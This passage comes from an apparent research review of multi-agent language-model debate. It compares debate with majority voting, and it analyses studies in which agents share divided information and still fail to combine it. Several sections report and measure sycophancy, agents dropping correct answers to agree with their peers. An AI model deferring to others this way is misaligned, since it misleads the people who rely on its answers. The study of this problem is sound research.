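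In Choi and colleagues' debates, the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat between rounds one and five on most benchmarks. The researchers also tested the prediction directly on formal logic questions by running the next round five times from the same point. The average accuracy across those runs was within 2.5 points of the accuracy in the round before.

However, Qwen's average accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% in round one to 40% in round five. A larger drop seems to have come when the agents first read each other's answers. Qwen agents working alone got 81% of the arithmetic questions right, but averaged 54% after the first debate round. On GSM8K, their accuracy fell from 87% to 77%. The theorem does not predict these losses. A presence effect from the longer prompt may have caused them, but the experiment had no condition to test this.

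Choi and colleagues also froze each agent's answer as soon as it was right, so that messages could correct mistakes but could not spoil correct answers. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose to 83%, compared with 77% for the vote. Freezing answers this way requires knowing the right ones in advance, so the result shows only how much debate could gain if agents never abandoned a correct answer. A practical substitute, in which agents keep an answer that matches the previous round's majority, improved on ordinary debate but was still slightly less accurate on average than the vote.

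### Changing the assumptions

Several papers describe conditions under which debate should beat a vote. Each drops a different assumption of the counting model.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an argument by Hu and colleagues (2025) that drops the assumption that a response only adds to the count for its answer. In Hu and colleagues' model, each response reflects an underlying concept, roughly a way of understanding the question. An agent that reads the responses treats them as evidence about which concept is correct. It multiplies its initial belief in each concept by the probability of the question and of every response under that concept. A detailed response that would be very unlikely under any wrong concept can therefore outweigh several vague ones.

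Hu and colleagues prove that debate can beat a vote if, among other conditions, at least one of the first responses fits the true concept better than it fits any other concept. The proof assumes much of what experiments need to establish, because the probabilities of the agent reading a good response must already favor the truth. It also treats the responses as independent evidence, which copies of one model rarely provide. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same kind of mathematical model to show that correlated responses can entrench a shared mistake.

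Yoa and colleagues argue that the two theories are compatible because they describe different situations. If the agents are interchangeable, debate neither helps nor hurts on average, but if one of them has a clearly better response, debate can spread it. In their own system, one agent answers alone and consults a peer only when its word probabilities suggest it is unsure. They report that the system matches the accuracy of multi-agent methods while using about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent.

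In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) change two other assumptions. They generate ten answers and start the debate with five chosen to include as many different answers as possible, rather than five random ones. They also stop giving every answer equal weight by having each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10, and they train the models to state it accurately and to take other agents' confidence into account. They prove that if more confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round.

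Averaged over the six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.3% with ordinary debate, 74.3% with a vote, 74.9% with debate that started from diverse answers, and 76.0% when that debate also used confidence scores. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.7%, 68.5%, 69.5% and 70.8% under the same conditions. Some of the improvement came from the extra training. When the models started with diverse answers and learned to pick the best one, but did not use confidence scores, Qwen reached 74.0% and Llama 70.0%, so the confidence scores added roughly 1 to 2 points.

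The evidence for diversity is weaker. The starting set included a correct answer more often when answers were chosen for variety (91% of the time for Qwen, up from 79%), but this method chose from ten answers, while the vote used only five. In ordinary debates, the diversity of the first answers barely correlated with the gain from debating (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama). *Hear Both Sides* (2026), which tests selecting diverse messages for agents to read, also reports mixed results compared with a vote.

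Liu and colleagues drop the assumption that agents learn only how many peers chose each answer in a debate. They add a term for "private critique", an agent's own assessment of the reasoning it has read. If this assessment favors the right answer by δ more than the agent's current belief does, the agent's expected belief in that answer rises by δ divided by the agent's new total count. This total grows every round, so the benefit per round shrinks. Answers also become more correlated as the debate goes on, which may explain why accuracy often peaks early and then falls.

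To strengthen this critique, Liu and colleagues trained each model on disagreements among its own answers. The model generates several solutions to a math problem, reads two that reach different answers, and tries again. It earns a reward for correct answers at both stages. They then had five agents debate for one round on four math benchmarks.

| Average accuracy | Ordinary training: vote | Ordinary training: debate | Debate training: vote | Debate training: debate |
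|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

After ordinary training, debate and voting were about equal. After debate training, debate led by 1.7 to 4.9 points, but the vote used five answers while the debate generated ten. Liu and colleagues also report votes by the same trained models with 32 answers per question on three of the benchmarks and four on the other. These votes averaged 37.4%, 60.2% and 65.0% for the three models, higher than debate in each case. They mostly required more computation than the debates, so the results don't show which method is better for the same amount of computation.

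### Whether there is a correct answer to find

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, start from a limit on what a debate can recover. If one agent out of five has the right answer and the other four share a wrong one, the vote fails but a debate could still succeed. If all five are wrong, the agents would have to work out the right answer during the debate. Zhao and colleagues divide the gain over a vote into three parts:

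gain = H × R + W × I − V × L

H is the share of questions where the vote is wrong but at least one agent starts with the right answer, and R is the fraction of those that the debate gets right. W is the share where no agent starts with the right answer, and I is the fraction of those that the debate gets right. V is the share where the vote is right, and L is the fraction of those that the debate gets wrong. The equation is true by definition, so it takes evidence to learn which terms matter in practice.

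In one test, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B answered 300 questions on various academic subjects. A vote before any messages was right on 72.3% of the questions, and at least one agent was right on 84.0%, so the gap between the two, H, was 11.7 points. After five rounds of debate, the group was right on 76.3%, a gain of 4 points. By then, at least one agent was right on only 76.3% of the questions, so on at least 7.7% of them, every agent that had started with the correct answer had abandoned it.

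Across the experiments, groups with a larger H tended to gain more from debate, but having a correct answer available did not guarantee a gain. On a set of math problems, groups based on another model, OLMo-3-7B, had an H of 3.3 to 6.3 points but were less accurate after debate than in their first vote.

Zhao and colleagues also compared ordinary debate with a vote among 20 answers per question, using a similar computing budget. With Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% and the vote 71.6%. With OLMo-3-7B, debate averaged 60.1% and the vote 58.2%. Most of debate's lead with Qwen came from one set of 60 questions about moral judgments, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. With OLMo, each method scored higher on four of the eight question sets. These models are newer than those Choi and colleagues tested but still small, so the results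 may not apply to the largest models of 2026.

Zhao and colleagues' full system ends with a vote followed by a model acting as judge. Applying this final step to the first answers raised average accuracy from 76.1% to 76.5%. Applying it after two or three rounds of debate gave 78.3% and 78.5%. The debate therefore added about 2 points beyond what the final step achieved alone, though some of that gain could come from giving the agents another attempt.

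They also tested directly whether agents respond to the quality of an argument. They took saved debates in which at least one agent was right and another wrong, and changed only what the receiver read from its peers, keeping the question, the receiver's first answer and the set of candidate answers the same. In one version, the receiver read either correct or incorrect reasoning of equal length, with every mention of the final answer removed. On both benchmarks tested, both models favored the right answer more after reading the correct reasoning than after reading the incorrect reasoning. The receivers were therefore responding to something in the reasoning besides the stated conclusion, contrary to the counting model.

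In another version, the receiver read three short messages supporting the right answer and then wrote a new answer. Average accuracy was 65.5%, compared with 32.5% after neutral messages. The increase was 56 and 58 points for OLMo but 14 and 4 for Qwen. This result shows that the messages influenced the receivers, but because all three supported the right answer, a receiver that simply followed its peers would also have improved.

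## Debating agents that adopt each other's wrong answers

An agent that reads its peers' answers in a debate may correct a mistake, but it may also abandon a correct answer. Several papers attribute this second outcome to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with others even when they are wrong. Early work on sycophancy studied models that adjust their answers to suit a user. An agent is sycophantic toward its peers when it adopts an answer because another agent asserted it or many agents share it, rather than because the reasons for it are sound.

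An agent that switches from a right answer to a wrong one has not necessarily adopted a peer's answer sycophantically. It may have weighed its peers' answers sensibly and been unlucky. It might have changed its answer on a second attempt even without any messages. Or the longer prompt may have disrupted its reasoning. The final answer looks the same in each case, so researchers need controlled comparisons to tell these explanations apart.

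### Debates between stronger and weaker models

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested debates among three models of unequal ability. Working alone on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4o-mini answered 82.6% of questions correctly, Llama-3.1-8B 55.6% and Mistral-7B 34.0%. The researchers formed ten different groups of three agents and had each group debate for two rounds, using 100 questions each from MMLU, CommonsenseQA (a test of everyday knowledge) and GSM8K. They repeated every test with five random seeds.

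| Accuracy of the vote before and after debate | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| One GPT, two Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
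| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |

All ten groups did worse on CommonsenseQA after debating, and seven did worse on MMLU, but six improved on GSM8K. Many of these changes are within the margin of error, but the fall from 40.0% to 28.0% is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Across all groups and rounds, agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when neither of the other two agents shared it. Wynn and colleagues take this as a sign of social influence. However, a sensible agent should become less sure of an answer that nobody else gave. Agents also tend to be alone with a correct answer on hard questions, where they might change it on a second attempt even without seeing other answers. The experiment had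 no condition in which agents revised without messages, so it can't show how often they would have abandoned correct answers anyway.

The researchers then tried to make agents put correctness ahead of agreement. They borrowed the idea from political science, where small payments for correct answers reduce partisan bias in surveys. In a new prompt, they told each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximize its total. Harmful switches did not fall significantly, and in many cases became more common.

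This failure is compatible with sycophancy, since a promised payoff may be too weak to overcome a trained habit of agreeing. But an agent that switched because it judged the other answer more likely to be right would also have no reason to act differently when promised a payoff. Both versions of the prompt also asked for "an updated answer", which may have encouraged agents to change something.

### When an agent should switch

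An agent can be right to switch answers even when the new answer turns out to be wrong. Suppose three agents answer a question with four options. Each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. One agent picks A and the other two pick B. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B is right is 76%, compared with 17% for A and 7% for the other two options together. The agent that picked A should switch to B, even though it will abandon the right answer about one time in six.

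In a real debate, the agent should usually give its peers less weight than this, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and some peers may be less capable than the agent. Suppose GPT-4o-mini disagrees with two Mistral agents that agree with each other. Given the MMLU accuracies above, and again assuming independent errors, its answer is about six times as likely to be right as theirs, so it should keep it. But the debate prompt describes the messages only as coming from "other agents", so GPT-4o-mini isn't told directly that they come from weaker models. If it switches, the cause could be this missing information rather than deference.

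Sycophantic adoption is therefore a matter of degree. It occurs when an agent gives its peers' assertions more weight than its knowledge of those peers justifies.

### Rating and changing agreeableness

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy in a debate as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's assigned task. They use three measures:

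- **Disagreement collapse rate:** the share of initial disagreements, with at least one agent right, that do not end with every agent giving the right answer.
- **Negative agreement rate:** how often an agent abandons a correct answer in the round after a disagreement.
- **Sycophancy score:** a rating from 0 to 100, given by GPT-5-mini, of how far an agent echoes others instead of reasoning independently.

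The researchers ran five-round debates with Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B on CommonsenseQA and on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With two agents, the collapse rate was 55% to 63% on MMLU-Pro and 80% to 86% on CommonsenseQA. With three agents, it was 27% to 37% on MMLU-Pro and 43% to 52% on CommonsenseQA.

For comparison, if two agents settled every disagreement with a coin toss, the collapse rate would be 50%. The measure also counts unresolved disagreements as collapses, so a high rate can result from agents agreeing on wrong answers or from both agents refusing to change their answers.

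Across the CommonsenseQA debates, the negative agreement rate and the sycophancy score correlated at 0.90. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents abandon correct answers mostly through superficial agreement. Part of the correlation probably comes from how they defined the measures. They instructed GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others, which includes agents that abandon a correct answer for a peer's answer.

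Their prompt experiment is more informative because it changes agreeableness directly. They wrote eight system prompts. In the first, they told the agent to prioritize accuracy even if that meant disagreeing, and in the eighth, they told it that its main goal was to please the other agents. They then tested combinations of these prompts, along with the ordinary prompt.

On CommonsenseQA, two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% depending on their combination of instructions, compared with 83.6% using the ordinary prompt. They did worst when both were told to please. A Qwen agent paired with a Llama agent scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, compared with 81.0% using the ordinary prompt, and did best when both were told to be independent. On MMLU-Pro, the best and worst combinations for this mixed pair were 5.9 points apart. The best results often came from combining an agreeable agent with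 a more independent one. Because the researchers picked the best and worst of up to 81 combinations after seeing the results, chance probably exaggerates these ranges.

Making agents very agreeable therefore does some harm. But in the two CommonsenseQA cases, the best combination of prompts improved on the ordinary prompt by at most about 1 point. Either a prompt cannot remove much of the models' agreeableness, or agreeableness causes only a small part of their errors.

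### Ten agents with relevant, unrelated or no messages

*The Cost of Consensus*, by Bertalanič and Fortuna, has the most useful controls, which test the effects of reading more text and of revising. Teams of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B answered questions from GSM-Hard and MMLU-Hard. GSM-Hard contains school math problems with larger and stranger numbers, and MMLU-Hard covers college math and physics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting.

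Every agent answered once and then revised twice. The researchers compared three versions of the revision stage:

- **Debate:** each agent read the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of the other nine.
- **Unrelated reasoning:** each agent read reasoning that peers had written for other problems in the same benchmark. These are mismatched messages.
- **Self-correction:** each agent saw its own last answer and the same request to revise, but no messages.

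In each version, the ten agents chose the team's answer by vote. The last two columns of the table below split debate's effect on accuracy into the change from adding unrelated reasoning and the further change from making the reasoning relevant (the content effect).

| | One agent, first answer | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning | Debate | Effect of adding unrelated reasoning | Content effect |
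|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% | +2.2 | −4.4 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% | −17.0 | −10.6 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% | −1.7 | −4.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% | 0.0 | −3.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% | −4.0 | +1.3 |

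Self-correction was more accurate than debate in all six cases. In some cases, debate still improved greatly on a single first answer. It more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard, for example, but accuracy rose even further when the agents revised without messages. Debate was significantly less accurate than the better of the two controls for Qwen and Ministral on both benchmarks, but not for Llama. It also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction.

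Qwen's GSM-Hard row covers 1,017 questions, while every other row covers only 100, each run three times. The published confidence intervals treat these as 300 separate results, so they understate how much the scores might change with different questions. On MMLU-Hard, debate scored 6 points below self-correction with Qwen, but this deficit disappeared when the researchers made the model's outputs more random. Debate then scored 61.7% and self-correction 60.0%, a difference that was not significant.

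The unrelated reasoning was coherent work on similar problems, so, like other mismatched messages, it may have given some general help. Relevant reasoning should give much the same help, so the negative content effects still suggest that making the messages relevant did not improve the vote. However, the two conditions differed in prompt length. Qwen's prompts on GSM-Hard totaled about 11,100 tokens per problem with unrelated reasoning and 15,800 in debate.

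### What the three measures of failure show

Bertalanič and Fortuna use three measures to explain why debate did worse. Each is hard to interpret without the same figure for agents that received no messages.

**Vulnerability** is the probability that an agent with a right answer gives a wrong one in the next round. In the last round of debate, it ranged from 6.9% to 21.4% in five of the six cases and was 70.0% in the sixth, Ministral on GSM-Hard. Ministral's agents did not move toward one another, which makes extreme deference an unlikely explanation. On average, 42.3% of a Ministral team supported its most common answer after debate, compared with 55.2% after self-correction. Unrelated reasoning also lowered Ministral's accuracy by 17 points. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from reading more text, an effect the researchers call contextual fragility.

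Qwen's vulnerability on GSM-Hard was 6.9% in debate, 6.2% in self-correction and 7.1% with unrelated reasoning. Its agents might therefore have abandoned almost all of the same right answers without debating.

**Modal adoption**, which the paper calls modal sycophancy, is meant to measure how often an agent abandons its own reasoning for the most common answer among its peers in the previous round. It reached 85.5% for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. In its additional experiments, the paper counts every agent whose answer matches the most common one, including agents that already held it. The 85.5% seems to include such agents too, since about 87% of the Qwen agents that had the right answer kept it in the last round. Before any messages, an average of 87.2% of the Qwen team already agreed on the most common answer, so a team whose members never changed their answers would score about as high.

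Changes in agreement are better evidence of influence. After debate, 90.1% of the Qwen team agreed on MMLU-Hard, compared with 81.7% after self-correction. For Llama on GSM-Hard, agreement was 67.6% after debate and 46.5% after self-correction. The messages made these agents agree more, but either persuasion or deference could explain this.

**The oracle gap** is Zhao and colleagues' H measured after revision, which is the share of problems where the vote is wrong although at least one agent is right. It reached 32.3 points for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where at least one agent was right on 53.0% of the problems but the vote was right on only 20.7%. The researchers interpret the gap as correct knowledge that the team discards.

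On multiple-choice questions, the gap partly reflects luck. If ten agents each guess at random among four options, at least one will be right 94% of the time. Agents that disagree more will therefore produce a larger gap. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was smaller after debate than after self-correction for all three models. Llama's was 24.3 points after debate, 41.7 after self-correction and 46.0 with unrelated reasoning. A large gap does not show that debate caused the team to lose anything.

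### Better individual answers and a worse vote

A result in *The Cost of Consensus* suggests another reason for debate's lower scores. For Qwen on GSM-Hard and Llama on both benchmarks, the average agent was more accurate after debate than after self-correction, but the agents' vote was less accurate. On GSM-Hard, the average Qwen agent scored 56.1% after debate and 54.0% after self-correction. The average Llama agent scored 36.9% after debate and 32.2% after self-correction, while the Llama vote scored 39.3% and 41.0%.

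In these three cases, the messages seem to have made individual agents slightly more accurate while making their errors more similar. Voting helps less when agents make the same errors, as the counting model in the previous section predicts. This can happen even if every agent updates its answer reasonably. In the other three cases, the average agent also did worse after debate, so the loss of independence cannot be the whole explanation.

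A low token limit can also make debate appear to fail. The researchers first allowed each agent only 350 tokens per answer on MMLU-Hard. By the last round of debate, 82.2% of Ministral's responses were cut off before stating an answer, and debate trailed self-correction by 26.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, the gap shrank to 3.3 points.

### Larger, reasoning and mixed models

Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated parts of the experiment with other models, using 100 questions per benchmark. With Qwen2.5-32B on GSM-Hard, debate scored 58.6%, unrelated reasoning 59.0% and self-correction 63.0%. On average, 96.5% of the team agreed after debate, compared with 79.3% after self-correction. The researchers conclude that larger models may be more sycophantic. The messages produced near-unanimity, but unrelated reasoning lowered accuracy almost as much as debate did, so the loss can be explained without deference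 to peers.

Qwen3-8B, run in a mode that writes out long reasoning before it answers, did better. On MMLU-Hard, the accuracy of its vote rose from 86% to 90% after debate, compared with 87% after self-correction. In the first round of revision, 3.3% of its agents went from wrong to right and only 0.6% from right to wrong. But on GSM-Hard, debate scored 72.0% and self-correction 73.6%.

Debate was still less accurate than self-correction in three of four tests with teams that mixed models. In the fourth, a team of five Llama and five Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard with debate and 50.0% with self-correction. These results come from a single run, but they show that debate may harm accuracy in one team and not in another, even when both include the same model.

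### Which control separates which explanation

No single comparison can identify sycophantic adoption. Each of the following comparisons tests for one possible cause of a switch.

| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| A second attempt | Revision without messages against the first answer |
| More text in the prompt | Unrelated text of the same length against no messages |
| A peer's stated answer | The answer alone against no messages |
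| A peer's reasons | The answer with reasons against the answer alone, or sound reasons against unsound ones |
| Excessive deference | The same message from peers the receiver knows to be more or less reliable |

In *The Cost of Consensus*, self-correction and unrelated reasoning cover the first two rows. The experiment does not cover the later rows because its debate messages always combined an answer, a stated confidence and reasons.

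*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates these elements with the same three conditions as Li and colleagues' medical test: no message, peers' answers alone, and answers with reasoning. The paper relates this to psychology's distinction between conforming to fit in and treating other people's judgments as information. The two distinctions don't match exactly, because a bare answer is also information, so an agent that adopts it is not necessarily trying to fit in.

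*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) also separates a peer's answer from its reasoning, and compares both with a lone agent that uses the same amount of computation. It collects the agent's answer right after the agent reads the messages and before it writes any reasoning, because reasons written after a switch may justify a decision the agent has already made. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) controls for added text by using filler about as long as the argument.

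The wrong answers that agents choose also help show whether peers' messages influenced them or merely confused them. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models on questions they had first answered correctly. On MMLU, the models adopted a wrong answer 11.2% of the time when one peer asserted it and 22.8% of the time when four peers did. Their new answers were concentrated on the option the peers had named. If the extra text had only confused the models, their answers should have been spread more evenly over the wrong options.

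Models adopted the wrong answer less often when one peer in an otherwise wrong group gave the right answer. The rate fell by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16.0 points on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The paper attributes this to what the dissenting peer said rather than to the break in unanimity. The models were therefore responding to what their peers said as well as to how many of them agreed. This fits the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where agents favored sound reasoning even with the final answer removed.

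The last row of the table is the most direct test of deference, and the main experiments above do not include it. An agent that updates reasonably should follow reliable peers more than unreliable ones and give ten copies of one model less weight than ten independent sources. Tests need to count useful corrections as well as harmful switches, because an agent that ignored every message would make neither.

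### What agreement is worth after agents have talked

People who use a team of agents often take agreement as a sign that the answer is reliable. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied when this is justified by comparing vote share, the fraction of agents that support the winning answer, with how often that answer was right. They tested teams that answered independently and teams that communicated in four arrangements.

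When agents answered GSM8K questions independently, vote share underestimated accuracy. Agents that were wrong tended to give different answers from one another, so even a winning answer with modest support was usually right. When agents passed messages along a chain on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, vote share overestimated accuracy. The questions differed as well as the communication, so comparing the two cases doesn't isolate the effect of communication.

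Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment provides a closer comparison because the model and questions stay the same. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen teams averaged 81.7% agreement and 66.7% accuracy after self-correction. After debate, agreement rose to 90.1% while accuracy fell to 60.7%. Treating agreement as the probability of being right would therefore have overstated accuracy by 15 points without messages and by 29 points with them. The agents' stated confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. After self-correction, agents with right answers were 4.2 points more confident than those with wrong answers, but after debate the gap was only 1.4 points.

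Huang and colleagues built a system that adjusts for this. For each question, it compares the run in which the agents communicated with a saved run in which the same agents answered independently, and it estimates the probability that the team's answer is right. The probability that a right answer received a higher score than a wrong one was 83.6% for their system, 73.5% for the best earlier trained method and 72.8% for vote share alone.

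Most of that improvement came without the comparison with independent answers. A version of the system that used only the team after communication reached 81.3%, and adding the independent run raised this to 81.9%, a difference within the variation between runs. The results support looking at how agents are connected and which of them tend to fail together, but they are only weak evidence that the independent run adds much once a system has that information.

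### When agents stop exploring different solutions

Agreement can be a sign of success when a question has one right answer, but on problems with many possible solutions it can stop a team from finding better ones. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) tested this in *The Interaction Tax* on 11 optimization problems that a program could score. They built teams from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using either a single model or a mix, and gave each team the same computing budget.

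They measured how much interaction changed a team's score compared with having its members work independently. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Change in average score | One model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents revise a solution in turn | +0.051 | −0.024 |
| A solver, a reviewer and a refiner | +0.044 | −0.035 |
| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 |
| Independent proposals, then one agent combines them | +0.012 | +0.016 |

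Interaction slightly helped teams whose agents all used the same model, but it hurt mixed teams unless the agents wrote their proposals without seeing one another's. After agents read each other's complete solutions, the average distance between their solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 within one round. Ann and colleagues call the resulting loss the interaction tax. Mixed teams working independently were also a harder baseline to beat, because different models did best on different problems.

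Chen et al. (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, report a similar pattern in teams of agents that generate ideas. The more densely the agents communicated, the sooner they converged. Chen et al. attribute this mainly to how the agents interact, rather than to a lack of ability in the models.

The evidence for the interaction tax is still limited. Most tests used only five runs per condition, and the measured advantage of mixed teams falls from 0.188 to 0.014 when one problem is excluded. The conference abstract of *The Interaction Tax* emphasizes that the first round of interaction made solutions worse 57% of the time, but this was 17 of 30 runs, a sample too small to distinguish the result from an even split.

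The effect of a message also depended on whether agents could check it. In one problem, agents had to choose items without exceeding a weight limit. Mixed teams that debated produced a valid solution in 10 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 for teams of one model. In another problem, where agents had to choose numbers so that no three were evenly spaced, mixed teams produced no valid solutions in 10 runs, while teams of one model produced 6. Ann and colleagues suggest that a critic can easily spot an overweight selection and say which item to remove, but has trouble finding three evenly spaced numbers among many combinations.

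## Teams that exchange the facts they need and fail to use them

In a debate, every agent sees the whole question and might have reached the answer alone, so a right answer doesn't show that it used anyone's message. Other experiments split the information among the agents so that none can solve the task alone. These agents exchange many messages and still often fail. An agent may never send a fact it holds, the receiver may not read it, or the receiver may read it and combine it wrongly with what it already knows.

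### Why splitting the information helps

Suppose two agents each hold a random whole number and have to decide whether the sum is even. An agent that ignores its partner's number will be right half the time, however capable it is. If agents can learn each other's numbers only through messages, one that is right 90% of the time must be using its partner's number. Experimenters don't need a separate condition without messages to check this, though they would in a debate.

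A score well above chance shows that the receiver used the sender's facts. A receiver that scores at chance may still have used them but misread the number or added wrongly. The answer also has to depend on both agents' facts, so that neither can guess it from its own. For example, an agent with 95 out of a possible 100 can usually guess which of them holds the larger number.

### Thirty tasks with divided data

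*SILO-BENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 computing tasks and splits the data for each one equally among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents. Ten tasks require agents to pool simple results, such as the largest number each one holds. Another ten, such as computing running totals along a list, depend mainly on data held by neighboring agents. The other ten, such as sorting the whole list, may require data from any agent. The total data grew with the team, so each agent's share stayed about the same.

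The agents communicated through direct messages, broadcasts to the whole team or shared files. For up to 100 rounds, they chose what to share, with whom and when. Each agent then submitted its own answer. All the agents in a team used the same open-weight model. There were 1,620 runs, one for each combination of task, team size, channel and model.

The table shows the share of agents that submitted the right answer and, as a measure of communication, the average number of messages an agent received from each of the others.

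| | 2 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1: right answers | 61.2% | 39.9% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1: messages | 2.80 | 1.19 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B: right answers | 34.4% | 14.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B: messages | 2.82 | 1.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B: right answers | 17.2% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B: messages | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

Across all team sizes, the three models averaged 36.9%, 16.9% and 8.2%. On the tasks that may require data from any agent, they averaged 11.7%, 8.8% and 1.0%.

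Qwen3 teams failed partly because some agents received no messages. If agents in a team of two received an average of 0.54 messages from their partner, at least 46% of them received none. Pairs of DeepSeek or GPT-OSS agents exchanged almost three messages in each direction, so a lack of messages is a less likely cause of their failures.

The number of messages is less informative in larger teams. With 100 agents, an average of 0.14 means that a typical DeepSeek agent heard directly from at most about 14 of the other 99. But if every agent sends its result to one coordinator, which then sends back the answer, the average is only 0.02. A team can therefore succeed with few messages, or exchange many and still leave out the necessary facts. The preprint of *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents sent nearly as many messages in failed runs as in successful ones, with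 averages of 27.4 and 31.2.

Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-OSS all the data and had it work alone. It was right 89% of the time with as much data as two agents would share, but only 14% with as much as 100 would share. Teams did worse than the lone agent at every size, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of coordinating. However, much of the decline with size also occurred when the agent worked alone. The size of the gap between teams and the lone agent is uncertain, because GPT-OSS teams of two averaged 62% in this comparison but 34% in the main results.

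### Where the facts were lost

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents often acquire enough information but cannot combine it. Their classification of about 300 runs only partly supports this, because agents lacked information at least as often as they failed to combine it. In 112 runs (37%), at least one agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough of the others. In 86 (29%), at least one agent had received all the data it needed and still answered wrongly. Both happened in 45 runs.

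In one run, an agent had to compute a checksum from the data of 100 agents. It heard from only 28 of them and submitted 208, when the right answer was 114. In another run, an agent received complete data and submitted 619 instead of 620. The second agent must have used nearly everything it received and then miscounted.

The classification doesn't separate facts that nobody sent from facts that arrived too late or that the receiver never read. With shared files, for example, an agent has to open a file to learn what it contains. The proportions may also not apply to the whole benchmark, because about half of the classified runs succeeded, a higher rate than any of the three models averaged overall. And in a team of 100, one agent submitting too early is enough to classify the whole run as early submission.

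The researchers' other evidence is that agents' answers were often partly correct. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek scored 88% for partial correctness but gave the right answer only 62% of the time. The researchers take this gap as a sign that agents held nearly all the necessary information. But an agent that is missing some data can still get close to the right answer. If it has heard from 80 of 100 agents, its estimate of the overall average will probably be close. On sorting tasks, partial correctness depends on the longest stretch of items in the right order, so one of two agents could score about half by sorting its own share and ignoring its partner.

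Results on individual tasks also depend on how many facts the answer requires. DeepSeek agents named the most common vote correctly in every run, but an agent whose own share of the votes is typical can do this without any messages. The DeepSeek agents got the checksum right only 6% of the time. A checksum combines every number, so missing even one usually changes the result. It also requires harder arithmetic, which could explain part of the low score.

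Changing the messages could separate the causes of failure. An experimenter could replace the sender's message with a complete and accurate list of its data. If the receiver then succeeds, the original message was at fault. If it still fails, the experimenter could change one number in the list at a time and see how the answer changes. No change in the answer suggests that the receiver isn't using the data, while a change of the wrong size suggests that it is combining the data incorrectly. Without such tests, a team that makes arithmetic errors can look the same as one whose members send messages but ignore those they receive.

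### Models that solve mazes alone and fail in pairs

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, included a control for whether a model can combine the information at all. They gave 32 models mazes on a 6×6 grid. In one condition, a single agent saw the whole maze. In another, it saw two copies, each with about half the cells hidden, which together showed the whole maze. In the third, two agents running the same model received one copy each and had to find a route by talking. They had up to 50 turns and had to agree on every move. A score of 1 meant they reached the goal, and 0 meant they got no closer to it.

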